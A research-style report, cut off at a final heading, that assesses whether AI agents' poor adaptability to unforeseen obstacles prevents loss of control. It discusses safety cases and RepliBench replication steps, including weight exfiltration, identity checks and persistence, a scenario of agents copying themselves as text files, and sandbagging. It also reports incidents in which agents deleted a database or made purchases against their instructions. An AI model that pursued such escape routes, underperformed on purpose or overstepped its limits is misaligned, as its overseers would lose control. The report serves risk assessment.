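# Adapting to unanticipated obstacles and the risk of losing control of AI systems

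## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many actions in sequence, through tools such as a web browser or a command line, to reach a goal. Suppose a company asks one to move its customer records to a new server. The written procedure has six steps: copy the records, check the copy, log in to the new server, load the records, compare the totals, and report back. On Monday every step works. On Tuesday the same agent gets the same job, but the new server refuses the login, which the procedure doesn't cover. The agent may keep trying the same password, stop and write to the person who assigned the job, or look for another way in, which the company might or might not have allowed.

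How AI agents handle unanticipated obstacles matters beyond office work. Some people argue that a system that handles them badly cannot escape human control, because it would meet many of them while trying to escape. It would have to copy itself to other computers, find the money or access to keep the copies running, and outlast the people trying to shut it down, all without having been prepared for the obstacles it met. Whether this argument holds for a particular system depends a good deal on what "new", "adapt" and "control" mean.

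### Obstacles and two ways past them

An unanticipated obstacle is something that blocks an agent's plan and that neither the plan nor the agent's instructions provided for. Adaptability is how reliably and efficiently the agent then finds a way to proceed. An agent that always succeeds but needs four hundred attempts is reliable but inefficient, and in some settings that many attempts will lead someone to investigate. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) similarly measures efficiency by the number of moves a player needs the first time it plays an unfamiliar game.

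Adaptability describes a result without specifying how the agent achieves it. Psychologists have long distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems for which one has no practised method, from crystallized intelligence, which is competence acquired through training on similar cases and is here called practised skill. An agent that encountered ten thousand refused logins in training can deal with another by practised skill alone, while an agent that has never encountered one has to work out what to do. An observer may see both agents take exactly the same actions.

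In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) based a definition of intelligence on this difference. He objected to AI researchers judging their progress by skill at chosen tasks, often board games and video games, because a developer can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program, as with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, such a table could play any video game well, but it would still be helpless in situations slightly outside the range its entries cover.

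OpenAI's program Five is a real system with the same weakness. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players at a restricted version with 16 characters instead of the full game's more than 100. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they were not given in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In his formal version, an "intelligent system" receives situations and feedback during a training phase and writes a "skill program", which is then evaluated on its own. He attributes intelligence to the system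 that writes the program and defines skill as the program's total score, averaged over all the ways the evaluation could run.

The division is less clear in real agents, and Chollet grants that outside the formalism the whole system keeps adjusting while it works. Tuesday's agent is an example, because the server's error message is feedback that a good agent uses.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object, since he offers his definition as a useful one among several. A risk assessment can leave the dispute open, but it must account for skills that come from built-in knowledge or extensive training, because an agent can do damage with them even if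 acquiring them took no fluid intelligence. Chollet himself calls task performance the right measure when handling the task as specified is the end goal.

### Four senses of "new"

A problem is new to the world if nobody has met it or anything much like it. Such problems are hard to find, so people who want them for tests have to build them. Designers at the ARC Prize Foundation required each of their games to differ from existing video games and from one another. To check whether two of their games were different enough, they tried to write a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If they could, the games were probably too alike.

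A situation can be new to a system's developers even when it is familiar to other people. Chollet distinguishes situations that a system has not encountered from those that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The second kind is harder to handle, and one of his examples is a household robot that must walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. People make coffee in that kitchen every morning, but the robot's developers have never seen it and could not have told the robot where the cups are.

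A problem is new to a model's training if it lies outside the training distribution, the range of situations that supplied the training examples. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to isolate this kind of novelty in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They collected 500 familiar positions that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, and made 500 strange ones by placing pieces at random, within the rules. They then asked language models for the best move in each position. The rules are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned them should break them equally often in both. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions and 51.6% of the strange ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2% and 72.0%, respectively.

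There are several reasons to treat those numbers with caution. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. When the researchers let another model, GPT-5, reason for longer, it played better and broke the rules less often in every kind of position, though it still did worst in the strange ones. Claude also wrote 14.4% of its answers in malformed notation, which the researchers counted as illegal moves, so the Gemini result is easier to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues could not inspect any model's training data, so it is a well-founded guess that the random positions were new to the models. Those positions may also have been harder in other ways. Still, the jump in illegal moves is difficult to explain if the models had a firm grasp of the rules.

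A problem that surprises a language model's developers may still be familiar to the model, because it has learned from more text than any developer has read. Even a puzzle that testers keep secret may resemble material the model has practised on. The ARC Prize Foundation found that a Gemini model's reasoning used the correct colour code for the foundation's older puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned the code.

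Finally, a problem can be new only to the agent's current plan. System administrators see refused logins every day, developers know about them, and the training data surely contain many, but the agent's plan included no step for handling one. An obstacle needs only this kind of novelty to count as unanticipated, and many of the obstacles that stop agents in practice (a full disk, a changed web page, an expired permission) are probably new only in this sense. An agent that fails at a game nobody has ever seen may handle all of them. Evidence about one sense of "new" therefore can't be applied to another without an argument.

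### What it means to lose control

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define "loss of control" narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes an agent that ignores one instruction and is then switched off by its user. A separate term, "loss-of-control incident", is useful for events in which an agent acts outside the limits its operator set, even if the operator soon regains control.

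*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) repeats the distinction between passive and active loss of control from the first edition of the safety report. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because competitors do so or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight.

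The argument about adaptability concerns active loss of control. When people instead hand control over, they also remove the obstacles by opening accounts, paying for computers and granting permissions. A system that stopped at every refused login could still end up running something its owners no longer understood if staff kept resetting its passwords.

Outcomes also differ in degree. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rate events by severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started). They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 concrete enough to put an economic cost on. They then proposed three degrees of loss of control.

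- Deviation covers events that cause some harm and are easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which is a United States government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The examples are real ones: a coding agent wiped a whole production database after an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest.
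- Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain with difficulty, possibly at great cost. In one scenario from the literature an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People do pull the systems offline in the end, against resistance, and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, the standard example being human extinction.

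Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Because none was a deviation, Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. In this report, a deviation counts only as a loss-of-control incident.

Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate on both scales of their chart. As a result, the chart does not distinguish an expensive accident that people stop within the hour from a cheaper one that they cannot stop. This weakness matters here because an agent's adaptability would make the most difference to persistence. An agent can wipe a database without adapting at all, but it might have to adapt a lot to keep operating after its owners have noticed.

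### Why a low score can look like reassurance

Researchers have treated adaptation as part of the danger for some years. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the combined abilities to acquire resources, copy oneself and "adapt to novel challenges". Autonomous replication alone means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The researchers gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to these abilities. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that this result gave no good assurance that the next generation of models would lack these abilities.

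Bengio and colleagues likewise list achieving goals "in spite of obstacles" among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. They judged in February 2026 that agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as loss-of-control scenarios require, partly because agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also noted that the length of task agents can manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this judgement could soon be out of date.

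An assessor who reads this will want a number for adaptability, and the most readily available ones are abstraction scores. These are results on benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles or games, chiefly the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper. Willison (2025) quotes Chollet as saying that failing ARC-AGI-1, the earliest and simplest of the series, signifies "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". Chollet was talking about intelligence and drew no conclusion about safety. But a reader who combines his remark with a list of the capabilities that loss of control requires could take a low score as proof that a system is harmless. That would be an inability argument, which claims that a system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires.

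Such a shortcut is more appealing because there is little direct evidence. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies, on systems available up to mid-2025, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. They had only two studies on autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions. A benchmark score is precise, but it may not measure the ability an escaping system would need, because the puzzles are designed to be entirely new, while a real obstacle may be as ordinary as a refused login.

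To judge the argument for a real system, an assessor first states it fairly, then identifies which parts of a loss-of-control scenario call for something new, compares them with what human offenders manage by routine, and allows for people who respond. The next questions concern measurement: what training has already covered, what abstraction scores capture, how agents perform in tests with real obstacles, and what blocked agents have done in recorded incidents. The assessor needs all of this before deciding how much weight a low score deserves.

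## The argument that poor adaptability keeps AI systems under control

Stated in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every route to active loss of control contains obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. An AI system can get past those obstacles only by using fluid intelligence.
3. This system has too little fluid intelligence to get past them.
4. Therefore this system cannot bring about a loss of control.

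The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. The argument depends mostly on the words "every" and "only". If even one route is free of such obstacles, a system can take it even if it copes badly with surprises. And if practice, luck or outside help can get a system past an obstacle, its lack of fluid intelligence no longer stops it.

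The argument can also sound stronger than it is if the meaning of "foresee" shifts. The first premise is close to certain if an unforeseen obstacle is just one missing from the plan. But a system needs fluid intelligence only when an obstacle is new to its training, and it is much less certain that every route to loss of control contains an obstacle of that kind. A defender of the argument needs to show only one such obstacle on each route, because a system that cannot get past it cannot finish.

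### What an inability argument has to prove

Engineers in dangerous industries set out claims like this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers should keep them up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

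*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that it could not do so given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could but reliably won't, and a deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

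The argument from poor adaptability is an inability argument, since it doesn't depend on monitoring, permissions or good behaviour. Much of its appeal is that it would still hold if every safeguard failed. But it may not hold for long. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that developers will need other arguments once their systems cross dangerous capability thresholds.

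Clymer and colleagues set demanding conditions for claiming that an AI system is unable to cause a harm. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, must work out how users or the system itself could cause the harm. It must then design proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The system must fail the tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at making it succeed, and there must be good reason to think that the fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the system has. The inability must last as long as the system is in use, even as it learns and people modify it. Finally, the red team must be nearly as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI system. Clymer and colleagues expect this last condition to be difficult to justify, because no red team will think of everything.

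A low score on unfamiliar puzzles supplies one item on that list, a failed proxy task, but only if the puzzles are good proxies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument about cyberattacks, in which the developer replaces the claim "this model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" with the claim "this model fails a set of hacking exercises". The replacement is legitimate only if the exercises and the test conditions represent the real world, so the developer has to state that as a separate claim and defend it. Anyone who replaces "this model cannot get past obstacles" with "this model scores low on puzzles" has to defend the equivalent claim about the puzzles.

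Goemans and colleagues also advise developers to test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. For loss of control, this means testing the route that requires the least improvisation. A system proven unable to invent a new technology might still be able to keep running on a server that nobody checks.

The requirement to fine-tune creates a problem specific to adaptability. Designers of puzzle benchmarks try to prevent practice, because after practice the benchmark measures learned skill instead of fluid intelligence. But a safety case has to show that the system would fail even after someone had trained it to succeed. If a model fails a set of unfamiliar games and then passes them after a week of training on similar ones, the original result may still be a fair measure of its fluid intelligence, but nobody could still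 claim that the model is incapable of passing the games.

A deeper problem with testing for the unforeseen is that experts may not know what to test for. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional cyberattacks, which experts can list from past experience, from novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. They propose no capability test for novel attacks, and rely instead on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. They say this could fail because the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

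The adaptability argument is about obstacles that nobody can foresee, so its defenders cannot list them for a test. They can only test a sample and hope it is typical. The emergency procedure also helps them less than it helps against people who misuse a model, because they need to rule out a system that people can no longer take offline.

Finally, a low score may understate a model's ability. Testers may have used poor prompts or withheld useful tools, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that models at the time could sandbag. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

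### Who has said what

The four-line version above is a reconstruction. The researchers and commentators closest to it each assert some of its parts, often for different reasons.

Bengio and colleagues come closest to an official statement of this argument, but they doubt that agents could work alone for long enough partly for other reasons, namely that agents consistently failed at longer tasks and lost their place in the work. Their claim that agents "often" cannot adapt is also much weaker than the premise that a system lacks the ability. They give further grounds for reassurance that have little to do with adapting. Models could not reliably complete some known steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks that cloud computing companies require, and a full scenario would need several capabilities working together over a long time. Their judgement is about the agents of early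 2026 and before, and an assessor would also have to consider the incidents that agents have been involved in since.

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the link to safety more directly. Its author suspects that large language models (LLMs), the models behind today's chatbots and agents, owe most of their skill to patterns in their training data. If so, the author writes, "while it lasts, weak fluid intelligence is great news for alignment risk", the risk that a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

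The author's reason is that a system secretly working against its developers would have to fool capability tests, specialised AI overseers and tools that examine its internal workings, all at once, and that might take very good general reasoning. This claim is narrower than the four-line argument because it assumes that the overseers are in place and working. The author is also tentative about the premise, and gives only about a 20% chance that this weakness seriously slows AI progress compared with one group's fast forecasts.

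Chollet has argued that current systems lack the ability to adapt. "Memorization works, as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). In a podcast interview the same year, transcribed on Preposterous Universe, he compared a language model to GitHub, a website where programmers store code. He said that a programmer knows far less than the website contains but can write something new, whereas "the database cannot adapt". The interviewer suggested that he must see little risk of AI taking over the world, and Chollet agreed. His first reason was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not exist and that nothing then available would lead to it.

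His other reasons do not fit the inability argument well. He described intelligence as a path-finding ability that comes without goals, and said that a dangerous machine would need autonomy, values and the power to set its own goals. He added that a machine with all of those would be dangerous "even before you add intelligence". This contradicts the idea that a lack of intelligence makes an autonomous agent safe.

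His factual claim is also dated. He was talking about models that, by his account, could not solve a puzzle from his own ARC benchmark that a four-year-old can. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, the better models of 2026 score about 80% on ARC-AGI-2, a later benchmark in the same series.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs the company AMI Labs, rejects the idea of an AI takeover. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that a system can plan if it has a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action. He regards language models as essentially a dead end. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slowing the race for more powerful models before people lose control of them. LeCun replied in Paris in September 2026 that language models are "very limited in their capabilities",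 according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

A month later in Seoul, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only replays accumulated human knowledge (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*). The exception for software is a problem for the argument here, because a system that copied itself from computer to computer would be doing software work much of the time.

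LeCun sometimes switches to a different argument without saying so. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that extinction doesn't worry him. But after OpenAI's agents acted on their own against the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed the people who had failed to isolate the agents properly, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. In his view, the agents had done what their developers designed them to do. This is an argument about control, because if better isolation would have prevented the incident, then safety depended on isolation and the agents' limitations were not enough.

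### Substitutes for insight

Chollet himself partly grants an objection to the premise that only fluid intelligence will suffice. In the podcast interview he said that "with enough memorization, you can actually reproduce the same outcomes as intelligence". A system with very broad practice might therefore get past every obstacle on some route without solving anything new. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes the stronger suggestion that training on varied agent tasks may give models practised habits for exploring a situation and updating on what they find. An agent could then have a general routine for unfamiliar cases, such as reading the error message, trying the easiest alternative and undoing whatever failed. The commenter would like better evidence for this, and the strength of the objection depends largely on what agents' training has covered.

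Defenders can reply that remembered solutions fail when an obstacle only looks familiar. Chollet gives the example of a question that differs from a well-known one by a single word that changes its meaning. He says the model gives the usual solution anyway and cannot tell that it is wrong. The illegal chess moves that Pleiss and colleagues found in strange positions fit this description. For the defenders' argument, one such failure is enough if it happens at a point the system can't avoid.

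The reply is less convincing for agents than for the chatbots Chollet was discussing. He argued that without human feedback, a model has no basis for choosing its second answer over its first. But when a server rejects an agent's login, the agent gets immediate feedback without a human. The reply is more convincing when feedback is late or misleading, such as when a wrong step appears to work but sets off an alarm an hour later.

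When an obstacle does call for insight, an AI system may be able to make a large number of attempts instead, either as one agent or divided among many copies. Some of the puzzle results may already be examples of this. The commenter who discussed the ARC scores points out that an early version of OpenAI's model o3 cost $200 per puzzle to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote the equivalent of half a novel in reasoning for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though people can solve most of them at a glance. The commenter suspects a degree of "brute-forcing". If that is right, AI systems can pass tests designed to measure fluid intelligence by searching at length for a solution.

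The insight can also come from a person. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might direct a system to undermine human control out of malice, a belief that less human control would be better, or emotional attachment to the system. Chollet has described a way to divide the work in scientific research, with a human in charge of "the intelligence bits" and the model extending the human's memory. The same division would work equally well for other projects, including undermining human control.

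Defenders of the argument have fair answers to both points. Repeated attempts leave traces, and some obstacles allow only one attempt. Copies of the same model also share its blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake. A system that follows a human helper's directions is still under that person's control, and the police can treat the helper like any other offender. This last answer holds only while the helper stays in charge, and someone who helps a system get started may be unable to stop it later.

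### How long the weakness might last

This argument holds only while AI systems remain poor at adapting. The LessWrong author expects that researchers will eventually devise methods that learn from much less data, and that existing safety techniques may then stop working. Such a method could also improve very quickly, because the data and computing power to exploit it would already exist. One commenter concludes that weak fluid intelligence is bad for safety in the long run, because slow progress would give companies a strong incentive to look for a different design, and a successful one could produce a sudden jump in capability that nobody had prepared for. The commenter gives LeCun's research programme as an example of this search.

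LeCun answers that AI advances gradually, in many fields, so no superhuman system can appear all at once. Chollet, a fellow sceptic, disagrees about the timing. He said in 2024 that AGI needs a new invention, and that nobody can predict whether it will come the next year or much later. LeCun's view therefore supports defenders of the argument who are counting on a warning period, but Chollet's does not.

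A more modest defence is to apply the argument only to the current system and make a new safety case for each new model. This is reasonable but incomplete, because operators can change a system without replacing the model, by giving it better tools, a different harness or a longer memory. Another commenter notes that a model that never remembers its solution to a new problem has to solve it again each time, so even a simple way of learning during use would reduce its need for fluid intelligence. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take a model offline after releasing it for anyone to download. A safety argument for such a model therefore has to allow for improvements that other people will make later.

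### Necessary, sufficient or correlated

People who say that adaptability "matters" for loss of control may mean that it is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it tends to go along with greater risk. The inability argument depends on the claim that it is necessary, which has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version counts every way of getting past an unanticipated obstacle as adaptability, including practised skill. This version is close to a truism if every route to loss of control contains such obstacles. The stronger version says that fluid intelligence is necessary. Abstraction scores are relevant mainly to the stronger version, and it would be a mistake to defend that version by citing the plausibility of the weaker one.

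A single system could refute the claim that loss of control requires fluid intelligence, if it did badly on problems outside its training but still completed an entire route to loss of control, obstacles included. Since nobody wants that to happen, the evidence would have to come from a closed simulation with realistic obstacles. Completing one step would not be enough. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers, but it did not then have to pay for those servers or survive a search for them. No number of failures by systems that adapt poorly would prove the claim, because the easiest route may be one that nobody has tested.

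An assessor who treats a high adaptability score as proof of danger assumes that adaptability is sufficient for loss of control. The inability argument does not rely on this assumption, and Bengio and colleagues reject it. They argue that a system also needs a propensity to use its capabilities against human intentions, and that much depends on where people deploy it, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. One highly adaptable system that cannot escape human control because it lacks access to other computers would be enough to refute the assumption. A system that has access but behaves well for a month is weaker evidence, since it might behave differently later.

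A single case cannot refute the claim that more adaptable systems cause, on average, more loss-of-control incidents or worse ones. Testing it would require comparing many systems with similar access and permissions. Companies tend to give their most capable agents the most freedom, and freedom alone could produce more incidents, so a comparison that did not control for it would show little. Even a real correlation between adaptability and incidents would not support an inability argument, because it would only justify a lower estimate of the risk from a system that adapts badly, and that estimate could still be too high to accept.

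The correlation might also differ between minor and serious incidents. An agent that handles surprises badly may delete the wrong files where a more adaptable agent would have found a harmless way to finish the job, so poor adaptability could make minor incidents more common. Serious, persistent incidents probably demand more adaptability, so they could be more common among adaptable agents. A study that counted both kinds together could find no correlation, even if adaptability made the serious incidents much more likely.

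## Which steps of a loss-of-control scenario call for something new

Defenders of the inability argument claim that every route to active loss of control contains obstacles that only fluid intelligence can get past. An assessor can check this by listing the steps in a route and working out what each one requires. Nobody can do this for every possible route, so it makes sense to start with the routes that look easiest.

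### Routine, variable and opposed steps

A step is specific enough if an observer could confirm that the agent had completed it. For example, a step should be described as "a copy of the system is running on a computer that its operator doesn't control" rather than "the system escapes", which is too vague.

Some steps are routine, meaning that one set of written instructions works nearly every time. Others are variable, meaning that the method is well known but the details differ from place to place, and the agent discovers them only on arrival. For example, it may try to install a program on an unfamiliar computer and find that a component is missing. A step is opposed if somebody has taken measures to prevent it or is trying to prevent it at the time.

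The same event can be marked differently depending on its cause. If the new server rejects the agent's login, the step is variable when the cause is an expired password and opposed when the cause is a company rule that only human staff may log in. The agent may see the same error message in both cases.

Routine steps call for nothing new. Variable steps produce obstacles the agent did not plan for, though practised skill may be enough to deal with them. Opposed steps are harder to judge. A standard identity form is a fixed barrier that thousands of people fill in every day, so an agent may know exactly what the form requires and still be unable to supply it. Defenders who change their methods while the agent is working are more likely to confront it with something outside its training.

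For each step, the assessor should also record whether there is another way to complete it, because the inability argument holds only if the agent can't avoid the obstacle. For example, a company that gives its agent a cloud computing account with a payment card attached has already removed an identity check. Finally, the assessor should record the consequences of a failed attempt, which can range from losing a few seconds to alerting a security team.

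### RepliBench

Autonomous replication is one route to loss of control. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, divides it into four domains: obtaining resources, exfiltrating the model's weights (copying them out of where they are stored), replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for a long time. The team wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these domains and tested five leading models on them.

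Black and colleagues did not mark the domains as routine, variable or opposed. A reasonable marking would be:

| Domain | Likely mark | Where something new might be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Routine with an existing account, opposed at identity and payment checks | Getting past a check that requires a real person |
| Exfiltrating weights | Opposed | Dealing with security that the developer keeps secret |
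| Replicating onto computers | Variable | Making the copy run on unfamiliar hardware and software |
| Persisting | Variable at first, opposed once people notice | Coping with surprises over a long period, and then with a search |

The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and exfiltrate weights when security was simple. They struggled to pass "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies a new customer's identity, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but that the full ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

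The failed identity checks are weak evidence of poor adaptability, because the agent may have lacked only a legal identity. Someone with no passport would also struggle to pass such a check, however high their fluid intelligence, and an agent with very little fluid intelligence could pass if a person lent it their name and documents. The agent's trouble with lasting deployments is better evidence for the inability argument, since keeping a program running for months means dealing with whatever goes wrong in that time.

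The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. These scores are "pass@10", meaning a model gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model can therefore score 50% while failing most of the time. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50% when p is about 6.7%, or one success in 15 tries. Each family's score is also an average across tasks, so a model could score 50% by solving half the tasks every time and the other half never.

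Pass@10 is a sensible measure for a safety test, because an assessor wants to know whether a model can do something at all. It is a good guide to real-world outcomes only where an agent can fail up to nine times and still try again.

### Later results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives later results. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The institute normally ran each task ten times per model, and these figures appear to be averages over those attempts. If so, they are not comparable with the pass@10 scores.

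The improvement was uneven across the four domains. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best on simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at replicating onto the computers and keeping access to them. This pattern partly supports the inability argument, because the later steps involve more surprises. But it doesn't show whether the models lacked fluid intelligence or had little practice at running servers.

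An average score for a domain can also hide one obstacle that blocks the whole route. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, with more varied results elsewhere. A model could do well on these tasks by handling most of the work of renting a computer, yet still fail an identity check. That check would then protect people only if every supplier required it.

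The UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. Its tasks were simplified, so success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, though the lack of attempts reflects their behaviour more than their abilities.

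Scores on separate tasks may overstate what models can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants that May, describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably on real tasks. But the institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do at their best.

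The figures also describe models that are more than a year old. The Singapore document reports that cyber capabilities increased significantly with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that scientists broadly expect similar capabilities to spread to other models, including some that anyone can download. Better cyber capabilities would help most with exfiltrating weights. They would not help an agent get a passport, and it is less clear how much they would help it keep a copy running for months.

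### What the evidence review concluded

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and looked at eight properties that published scenarios treat as important for loss of control. These were autonomous replication, agency, goal misgeneralization (pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training), persuasion, reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. The review covers the ability to get past unanticipated obstacles mainly under autonomous replication, not as a separate property. It divides autonomous replication into exfiltration and adaptation to the new environment.

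Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to other settings. They settled disagreements by majority vote and then used fixed rules to turn the judgements into labels.

Autonomous replication received the lowest grade, "speculative", because the only two studies disagreed. The reviewers counted RepliBench as weak evidence against the property and the study by Pan and colleagues (2025) as weak evidence for it. Both studies received "reasonable" on the first question and "caution" on the other two. In other cases, "speculative" can mean that a study has a serious flaw.

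The two studies conflict less than the label suggests. Black and colleagues tested many separate tasks, whereas Pan and colleagues tested fewer but more integrated scenarios. Neither team observed a system replicating and sustaining itself without human help through a realistic chain of obstacles. RepliBench counts as evidence against replication only because the models of the time fell short, and Black and colleagues expected that the remaining gap could soon close, so someone deciding about next year's models could reasonably read the same results as a warning.

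Uuk and colleagues also checked how much their labels depended on how strictly they scored. Autonomous replication stayed at "speculative" under stricter scoring and rose to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring, so the rating gives an assessor little reason for either confidence or alarm.

The review's cut-off for systems was mid-2025, and the researchers stopped searching for studies that August. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. No study did well on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment, and for the most dangerous properties it may be impossible to do much better responsibly. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a system can replicate beyond human control would risk letting it do so.

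### Agents that spread as text

RepliBench includes exfiltrating weights because a system that runs independently of its developer needs its own copy of the model. But an agent can spread without one. For example, an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, uses a model that runs on a company's servers. Anyone can download the harness. A few text files distinguish this agent from others, and they contain its instructions, its character and some notes on what it has done.

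Those files take up about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. If the agent puts its text files on another computer and starts the same harness there, it has made a working copy of itself without needing to copy the weights, because the new copy sends its requests to the same commercial model.

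This removes the need to exfiltrate weights and to find hardware powerful enough to run a large model. To replicate, the agent only has to move small files and start widely used software, which is largely routine on a familiar system, though some details will vary. It still needs a computer to run on and money to pay for the model, and strong models are expensive to run all day, so obtaining resources may be the hardest step.

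Persistence is also different, because the company that runs the model can cut the copies off without finding the computers they run on. This makes the scenario easier to stop than one in which the system has its own weights. But the company first has to recognise the copies, and their requests may look much like those of paying customers running agents for ordinary reasons. An agent that switches to a freely downloadable model avoids depending on one company, but it needs more computing power, and the model may be worse at long tasks.

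The copies don't all have to be good at solving problems. Agents can edit their own text files, and some edits will happen to make a copy better at staying in operation. If those copies make more copies, the population can come to use methods that no single agent worked out. This kind of selection substitutes for insight only after replication is under way, because it needs many copies that survive long enough to vary. It therefore can't explain how the first copy gets past its first obstacle.

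Defenders of the inability argument can fairly say that this scenario is not strict loss of control. People can regain control as long as a few companies can cut off the models that the agents depend on, and the likely harms (fraud, spam, stolen computing time) resemble those of computer viruses. But the scenario weakens the broader claim that systems with poor adaptability can't spread at all. It also shows why an assessor should not assume that failure to exfiltrate weights rules out every form of replication.

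### Handing over control

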